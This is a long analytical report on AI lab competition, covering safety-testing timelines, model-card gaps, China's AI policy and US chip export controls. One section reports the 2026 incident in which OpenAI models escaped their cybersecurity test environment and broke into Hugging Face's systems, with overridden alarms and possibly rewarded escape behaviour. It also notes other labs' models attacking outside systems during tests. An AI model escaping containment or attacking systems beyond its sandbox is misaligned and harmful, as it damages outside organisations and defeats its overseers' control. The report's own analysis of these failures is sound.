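Microsoft's motive is easier to establish because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, stated it publicly. In February 2023, he told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance", referring to Google. Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, and its new Bing beat Google to market, as Pollack Media noted. Within days, Bing's chatbot had threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved them. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions.

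Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so the public was using a form of the model five weeks before OpenAI launched it, while OpenAI was still finishing its preparations.

### Testing times from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer. Its later models often had much less time.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week and invited staff to a launch party before knowing the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests took nine days and that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch date and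 shortened tests are consistent with pressure from Google, but the accounts of motive come from unnamed insiders.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model. People involved blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also defended testing earlier versions of its models, saying they were basically identical to the released ones.

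Automation makes the number of days a poor measure of how thoroughly a company tests. Testers can now run ten thousand questions through a model overnight, which would once have taken a team weeks. But some faults appear only when an expert spends a long time with a model and investigates odd results. Shortening the tests did little harm if it mostly removed idle time, but if it removed the expert's second month, OpenAI would have missed the kind of danger that the GPT-4 tester described.

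### Models without safety documents

Companies usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Several models in 2025 came out without one:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.
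- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said that it needed no separate system card because it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

The companies were competing to release better models, but no public document shows that a particular rival's launch caused any of these gaps. A company may have run tests without publishing a card, but outsiders then can't check those tests while deciding whether to use the model. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so they can no longer gain time by delaying it.

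### From a second code red to the releases of autumn 2026

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. According to press reports of his memo, he postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products so that staff could make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had not determined its release date.

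The memo is good evidence that a rival changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the products Altman postponed were commercial and the reports do not show how long OpenAI tested GPT-5.2. The episode also distinguishes rivalry from ordinary profit-seeking, since advertising would have earned money sooner, but OpenAI delayed it to avoid losing users to Google.

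Releases came faster still in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. The dates do not show that any company spent less time testing, because a company that tests several models at once could release one every two weeks and still spend three months on each.

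### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of other organisations. OpenAI had missed signs of the problem since late May.

On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months before the incident (Business Standard carries part of the story in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). In emails the Times had seen, the employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

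*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article by Yang (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety report seriously, had channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some AI development. He accepted that it needed to improve its security faster.

The emails show that OpenAI's release schedule took priority over a request for better monitoring, but not why OpenAI chose that schedule. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, blamed the lab for caring more about beating its competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure. His reading is plausible, but he is an outsider, and companies without close rivals also set deadlines and dislike missing them.

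Neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigation, as journalists described them, named competition as a cause. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists the explanations in OpenAI's report: the models were trying to complete their tests, OpenAI had failed to act on warnings, and its training may have accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. An automatic alarm had sounded on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Better monitoring alone would therefore not have been enough, because someone also had to be willing to stop the test.

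The outside investigators were poorly placed to find out whether the schedule influenced that decision. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days to study a vast amount of material. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The employees' warnings came months before the incident, so they probably fell outside that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The lack of a finding about competition is therefore not evidence that competition played no part.

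Staff could provide more evidence, but they may now be more reluctant to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissed staff published a letter disputing OpenAI's account. The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

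Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their own models attacked outside systems during tests. These incidents could mean all four companies were hurrying, or that nobody yet knew how to contain such models reliably. A company with no rivals could have made the same technical mistakes, though it would have had more time to notice them.

### Launches that companies delayed or cancelled

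Companies have also held back models when rivals were close. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, Anthropic judged that the model's hacking skills made a broad release irresponsible. It instead gave access to selected technology companies so they could strengthen their defences before other developers built models with similar skills.

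Anthropic's decision to limit customers' access to Mythos is strong evidence against the idea that competition forces companies to release whatever they have. But Anthropic had still built the model and could still use it internally, so a rival who feared what Anthropic could do with it would have had little reason to relax.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its Astra model, briefly paused some training and called off the release of GPT-6.1. Its closest rival, Anthropic, made no matching promise, and Jackson and Ford criticised it for not responding to the training pause. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also disclosed six further cases of worrying behaviour by its models, under a new system for reporting such problems.

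OpenAI had other reasons to be careful by then. Its models had attacked another company, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and it was under wide public scrutiny. Its actions show that it could withstand a delay, but not that it would have chosen one without the scandal. Anthropic restricted Mythos and held back the first Claude without comparable public pressure, so those decisions are better evidence of voluntary restraint.

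### Does rivalry make AI improve faster?

A company can release models more often without improving them faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, the best score rises about two points in seven weeks, whether a company releases one model in that time or four.

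Rivalry clearly affects release dates, but its effect on the rate of progress is harder to find. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the main acceleration in the index came in about April 2024, when the rate of improvement nearly doubled. If the race that ChatGPT started had quickly sped up progress, the index should have begun to climb more steeply in 2023. The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and they fit its timing better than the race does. But turning money into chips and data centres takes a year or more, so rivalry may have contributed after a delay.

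Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a gain of that size would have taken about four months. One result doesn't establish a trend, though GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week later.

The companies mostly attribute their faster progress to money and tools. In October, Google DeepMind credited the unusually good score of one of its Gemini 4 models to more compute and investment, and said that AI had not significantly sped up its research. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Such tools would speed up research even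 at a company with no competitors.

The investment behind the compute is harder to separate from rivalry. Investors would fund a technology this valuable even if only one company were building it, but several competing labs can each raise money by promising to win. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for a stock market valuation of more than $2 trillion. Inside Retail reports that executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans to go public.

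Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought shareholders might make such decisions harder. Shareholder pressure comes from ordinary profit-seeking and would remain even if there were no rivals.

Before ChatGPT, Google was the closest thing to a leader without a serious rival. It pioneered the technology behind ChatGPT and continued to improve its own chatbot, but kept it mostly inside the company. This suggests that rivalry greatly speeds up releases. Rivalry probably adds less to capability growth, at least at first, though this example cannot show how much Google would have spent on compute by 2026 without a challenger.

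### How much do companies spend on safety?

There appear to be no consistent public figures for the share of staff or compute that frontier developers devote to safety. The most quoted figure in this debate is a rough ratio from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, which said in 2023 that researchers building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to 1. The ratio describes the field at one moment, so it cannot show whether competition reduced the share devoted to safety.

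Safety researchers are difficult to count because the same work can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Anthropic notes that people dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is safety research. It makes models less harmful but also makes them better products. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 30 test for dangerous capabilities and 150 do this kind of training. It could honestly say that 3% or 18% of them work on safety, depending on whether it counts the training.

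Even an agreed figure for safety spending would not show whether a company was underinvesting, because that depends on what it would have spent with no rival close behind. Changes within one company are more informative. In 2021, Google promised to double its AI ethics team. After the code red, it laid off about 12,000 people, including at least three members of its responsible AI team, one of whom was the head of governance and programmes. Rivalry may have made the team easier to cut, but Google was cutting costs across the company.

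In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

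## China's AI plans since 2017

China is the rival American politicians and AI executives name most often when they argue for faster AI development. Its government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. It is much less clear whether the government itself is trying to reach AGI before the United States. Most of its published targets concern using AI in industry and public services, and it has restricted imports of American chips that would have helped its companies move faster.

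### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for more than 2,500 years. According to Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who wrote the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, in China. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported that the authorities blocked live coverage. Less than two months after the match, the government issued a national AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans into starting a space programme.

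Much of the evidence for this story comes from one newspaper article. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, two unnamed professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. The "Sputnik moment" in the Axios item and in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study of Chinese policy, appears to come from the same reporting. Kai-Fu Lee saw the excitement in Beijing firsthand, but he also invests in technology companies there.

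China's government was already planning for AI before Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo in May 2017, so his defeat did not start that planning. In May 2016, Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan (translated in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*), which they presented as part of an "Internet+" campaign that had begun in 2015. In February 2017, the government made a proposal called "AI 2.0" one of its science megaprojects, which brings substantial funding. Ke Jie lost three months later, and the State Council, China's cabinet, finished the national AI plan about six weeks after his last game.

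Lee Sedol's defeat had more time to influence policy, but when the government announced its first 15 megaprojects in July 2016, four months after the match, AI was not among them. AlphaGo probably helped supporters of an existing proposal win attention and money.

The engineer Pan Yunhe argued for that proposal in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan 2016). He mentioned AlphaGo and the roughly 140 AI start-ups that large American companies had bought since 2011, but he wanted AI mainly for Chinese cities, hospitals and factories. He thought the field was moving from "using a computer to simulate human intelligence" towards systems that combine people and machines. He wrote that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

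Pan's five research directions, which included "crowd intelligence" and self-driving machines, reappeared in the national plan. In November 2017 the science ministry appointed him to lead the plan's 27-member advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The plan ran to 2030, and Pan did not expect machines to overtake people before about 2076, so it is very unlikely that the government conceived the plan as a race to AGI. Pan and other advisers may have changed their minds since.

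### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), an English translation, gives these targets:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
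| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | A world lead in theory, technology and applications, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council wanted China to be ahead in AI. It wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and called AI "a new focus of international competition". It also presented China as responding to other developed countries that were already adopting AI strategies. It admitted that China lacked major original results, high-end chips and enough skilled researchers.

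The experts who translated the plan disagreed about how to read it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot", because the Moon landing had one clear goal, whereas the plan was more like a child's letter to Santa. He thought its main concern was China's domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added that the science ministry, which was losing influence, had driven the plan and stood to gain from it. Elsa Kania took the plan's international side more seriously, arguing that China might overtake the United States and pointing to provisions for sharing civilian advances with the armed forces.

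These readings are compatible, since a government can want better hospitals, a stronger army and a bigger budget for its science ministry at once. Axios summarised the plan three days after its release under the heading "China declares AI war with U.S." An American who saw only that heading would have thought Chinese restraint unlikely, though the plan was largely about industrial growth.

The State Council promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". It wanted the first AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI systems, in place by 2025. The dangers it listed at the start were lost jobs, breaches of privacy, and legal and diplomatic problems, so its main concern was not machines escaping human control.

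Whether the plan mentions AGI depends on the translation of one word, *tongyong*, which can mean "common", "general-purpose" or "universal". In a list of research topics, DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The China analyst Matthew Johnson translates the same phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). *Tongyong* AI is now the usual Chinese term for AGI, so Johnson's translation is defensible. But the phrase is only part of one item in a long list and has no target or date, and Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

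China's Ministry of Science and Technology budgeted modestly for an arms race. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, its 2020 call for research proposals under the plan, described a strategy of first drawing level with the leaders and then taking the lead. It budgeted 560 million yuan, about $80 million, for 22 research tasks. That is about a third of what Karpathy thought DeepMind had spent in 2016, excluding compute. In most subject areas, the ministry required applicants to raise at least as much again from other sources, and in some areas twice as much. Local governments could commit far more. According to Ding, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

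### Three aims that compete for the same chips

People who say that China is "racing" in AI may mean that it is trying to build AGI first, to spread AI through its economy faster than other countries, or to stop depending on foreign chips. These aims often support each other, but they can also conflict, and what a government chooses when they do is the best evidence of its priorities.

Suppose China could buy 100,000 advanced American chips. A government racing to AGI would buy them all and give them to its best laboratory for one very large training run. A government that cared most about spreading AI would also buy them, but would use many of them to run existing models for factories, schools and hospitals. A government that cared most about independence might refuse them and make its companies buy slower Chinese chips, so that Chinese chipmakers had customers.

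After the United States loosened its rules to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Graylin wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that Chinese companies needed official approval to buy the chip, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had yet been sold.

China's refusal of the best chips on offer is strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, because a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world within two or three years would be very unlikely to turn them down. It is weaker evidence against a long race. If Chinese leaders think AGI is ten or fifteen years away and expect Washington to cut off supplies again, it makes sense for them to accept a delay now and build up their own industry.

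### Official policy since ChatGPT

China moved early to regulate chatbots. *AIGC In China* (2023) records that the government published draft rules for generative AI services and asked for comments on 11 April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The final rules took effect that August. Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot to the public only at the end of that month, whereas Google had opened Bard in March. Graylin describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says officials still review models before companies can offer them to the public.

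The rules show that the government would accept slower releases in return for control over what chatbots tell people. They show less about its approach to AGI, because they exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A laboratory could train a very powerful model internally without breaking the rules.

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* translates the official account, in which Xi stressed self-reliance and development driven by applications. Johnson points to another line from the session, about the need to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". In that line Xi expressed a wish to beat competitors in AI generally.

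The main policy since then is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025. Through it, the government aims to get businesses, schools, hospitals and government offices to adopt AI, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its best-known targets are for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could reach these adoption levels with today's models, and it wouldn't need them to build AGI, which could be done in one laboratory. The programme also includes AI models for scientific research, which could later help researchers develop more powerful AI.

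The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 continues in this direction. According to Brookings, it makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. China is already strong in this industry because it can manufacture cheaply at scale.

In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), Xi called AI a new engine of growth and insisted that it must always stay "under human control". He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he offered developing countries 5,000 training places. His four main recommendations were on open development, security, cultural diversity and global governance, and none was about AGI or superintelligence.

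A speech to foreign guests is poor evidence of secret intentions, because a leader trying to win an AI race would also talk about cooperation. Xi's figures are more informative about priorities. He said that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, the 2017 plan's target for the core AI industry in 2030. If the two categories are roughly the same, China has met that target about four years early.

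### What the heads of Chinese companies want

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Johnson reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described AGI as the aim of his company, which makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, has described AGI as its aim too.

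Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his own investment fund. In a 2024 interview, he said the company's goal was AGI. He complained that Chinese technology companies had grown used to turning other people's inventions into products, and he argued that China could not remain a follower forever. He thought the real gap between China and the United States was in originality, and he wanted Chinese companies to contribute discoveries that others could use.

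Liang wants to reach the frontier, so an American company is right to regard DeepSeek as a serious competitor. But he argued from national pride and scientific ambition. Unlike Altman in 2015, he wasn't trying to keep AGI out of the hands of a rival he distrusted, and he didn't claim that an American AGI would be a disaster for China. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, which would make little sense if it thought a small lead would decide the fate of the world.

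Wu's motives are easier to guess, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and customers who believe in superintelligence will want more computing. According to Graylin, the company released its Qwen models for free to attract cloud customers, and its managers have been debating how much revenue this loses them.

Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions and finds that most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. Smaller companies' businesses fit that description. Graylin writes that Z.ai earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and MiniMax about 70% by selling access abroad. But a company can earn money from ordinary customers and still try to build AGI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

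Graylin describes these companies as fighting each other to survive, not carrying out a joint plan. He says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025. If that is right, one of China's most important advances was not a state project. The Chinese government has since paid closer attention and pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

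### How much they spend

American companies are spending far more. Brookings counts $650 billion of planned AI spending in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, an average of about $160 billion each. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is about a ninth of the American average, though Alibaba has since said that it may spend more. The four American companies' planned spending for 2026 is also more than four times the annual output that the State Council wanted from China's core AI industry by 2030.

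The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in computing power, because construction and electricity cost less in China. Chinese developers have also become good at saving compute. For example, many of their models use only the relevant parts of the network for each question, and others store numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need.

Low spending is also a poor guide to what a company wants. Brookings attributes the gap partly to US chip controls and partly to Chinese companies' smaller resources. Even a lab desperate to reach AGI would spend little on chips it could not get. The figures show that China is not matching the American effort, which affects how fast it can advance, but they do not show whether it wants to match that effort.

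### The case that the state is racing

Johnson makes the fullest argument that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. His strongest evidence is about organisations and local programmes that use the term openly:

- In 2020 Beijing's city government and national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its job is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people.
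- In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", to pool compute and to fund research on large models.
- Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.
- In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals for AGI research in several fields, including robotics and brain-inspired computing.

This evidence shows that some Chinese officials are interested in AGI, but a programme with AGI in its title is not necessarily part of a race to build it. Shanghai's list covers a wide range of AI research, and the competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for applications of general AI. Ding found that local governments and agencies pursued their own interests in the name of national AI policy. A fashionable label can help them attract companies and money.

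Johnson's evidence from national policy is weaker. He argues that a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry made AGI part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". But the official account he quotes refers to *tongyong* large models alongside models for particular industries, so the natural translation is "general-purpose models", such as those behind chatbots. He also says AI Plus in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI.

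He argues that frontier research and the spread of AI are "inseparable" in Chinese policy, because useful products pay for research and build public support, while better models make the products more useful. This is plausible, and a good answer to the view that a government must choose between them. But it makes his claim hard to test, because every robot factory then counts as a step towards AGI. The chip restrictions are more revealing because they forced the government to choose, and it gave up some speed at the frontier.

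Others see secrecy as a sign of a race. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. A government racing to AGI would take such precautions, but so would one protecting a valuable industry during a trade dispute.

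### The case that the race is mostly a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the Chinese race to superintelligence is mainly an American invention. He relies largely on the statements and plans of Chinese leaders and officials, and finds little evidence that they believe in such a race. He considers the fiction dangerous because people use it to justify haste and oppose regulation.

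Brookings and Graylin reach similar conclusions from the products Chinese companies sell and how they make money. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. This is a fair description of their present work, but the 2017 plan calls for civilian and military organisations to share their advances, and a government can demand access to a model later.

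The Cairo Review essay was written by someone who has also worked with Graylin on the subject, so the two accounts are not entirely independent and should not count as separate confirmations. Graylin spent decades building technology businesses in China, while Johnson writes for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that is generally wary of Beijing. None of this makes any of them wrong.

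Both camps accept that China wants to be a leading AI power, that it supports advanced research and that some of its companies want AGI. They disagree about how much AGI matters to the leadership compared with growth and self-reliance. The public evidence better supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Brookings. The government's measurable targets are for adoption and output, it has accepted delays for the sake of regulation and Chinese chips, and it has let its companies give away many of their best models.

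### What outsiders cannot see

The public evidence could still be misleading. Outsiders do not know what Xi and his advisers say about AGI in private, or what the army's laboratories are doing. Official documents pass through many agencies that each want a mention, so a phrase about AGI may reflect either a firm decision or one ministry's lobbying. Graylin acknowledges that American officials may have intelligence the public has not seen. Their warnings therefore deserve some weight, but outsiders cannot check them, and officials who favour chip controls or larger budgets have reasons to stress the threat.

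A very large secret project would be hard to hide completely, because it would need a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce in China. Companies would probably notice if the government took their chips. A smaller project, or an agreement that gave officials access to a private company's best model, would be much easier to hide.

China's aims may also have changed since many of these documents were published. AI made enormous progress in 2026, and leaders who saw AGI as a distant research topic in 2017 may now take it more seriously. American behaviour could influence them too. Ding found in 2018 that Chinese policymakers used US strategy in particular as a reference point, and the Cairo Review essay warns that talk of an arms race to AGI is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy.

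Several changes would be good evidence that the Chinese government had begun to race. It might move chips from many companies into one laboratory, tell developers to stop publishing their best models, or let companies buy every foreign chip they could get, even at the expense of Chinese chipmakers. The last would be the strongest evidence, because Beijing would be giving up its long-standing aim of building up those chipmakers.

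## US chip export controls and DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022 the United States largely cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from the machines that make them. These export controls were meant to slow a rival down, whereas OpenAI's founders and Google's managers had responded to their rivals by going faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and people drew opposite conclusions from it about whether the controls worked. Estimates from early 2026 put Chinese models about seven or eight months behind American ones.

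### A new aim: the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the change of aim three weeks before the rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long been content with a "relative" advantage in key technologies, using a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

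Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American chip scores 100, that the top score doubles every two years, and that China may buy chips that score up to 25. After six years the best American chip scores 800. On a sliding scale, the limit rises in step to 200, which is still a quarter of the best score. If Washington instead freezes the limit at 25, it falls to about 3% of the best score.

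Under the old aim, officials also knew when to stop, because two generations ahead was enough. Under the new one, any Chinese progress counts as a loss, even while American chips keep improving. The new aim therefore has no finish line, which is what distinguishes an arms race from a race to the Moon.

Sullivan gave two reasons. He said that the United States faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit. He also cited the sanctions on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Export controls could therefore weaken an adversary as well as deny it technology.

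The first reason was partly right, since China had said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. But Sullivan mentioned AI only briefly, and AGI not at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the goal of an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate the controls. Officials may have had that goal in private, but their public case was about military power. They made that case almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so public excitement over chatbots cannot explain the policy.

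### What the rules covered

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, listed the main restrictions. American companies now needed a licence to supply China with:

- **AI chips** above a set performance, and computers containing them.
- **Supercomputers**, including many parts and foreign-made products that depend on American technology.
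- **Chip factories** that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case.
- **Chipmaking machines**, along with items China could use to build such machines itself.

Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, so the rules covered expertise as well as goods.

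The bureau said that China used these technologies for weapons, military planning and surveillance. But a chip that can simulate a missile can also train a chatbot, and inspectors in China cannot easily check how a chip is being used. The bureau therefore restricted sales to the whole country, including civilian laboratories, even though it justified the rule by the danger from China's army.

### Why control computing power?

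Building a powerful model takes data, skilled researchers, good methods and compute. Researchers publish many of their methods and can change employers or countries, and anyone can copy data. The chips that provide compute are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border, and very few companies can make the best ones.

The United States also had unusual power over China's supply of AI chips. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres were American designs. It adds that the Chinese military had openly requested these chips in its purchasing records.

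Blocking chips alone would have given China a stronger reason to make its own. The Biden administration also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and their components, according to Time. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* names some of the few suppliers of these machines, including the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The plan's weakness was that Washington needed foreign governments to cooperate, yet Time pointed out that the October rules were essentially unilateral.

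### From a ban to licensed sales

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits, which cover the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with chip licences worldwide and controls on some models |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip |
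| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to judge H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | New rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

The first change closed a gap in the 2022 rules, which required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia had responded to those rules with the H800, which kept nearly all the processing power of its best chip, the H100, but had slower connections. The 2023 rules dropped the connection-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. The bureau also required companies to notify it of some sales just below the new limit, according to Sandler, Travis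 & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that went much further. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it extended licensing for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of closed models, which are the numbers set during training. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

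In 2025, Trump's administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president in person. He argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

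Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that American customers will not have to wait for chips. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment, and total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales.

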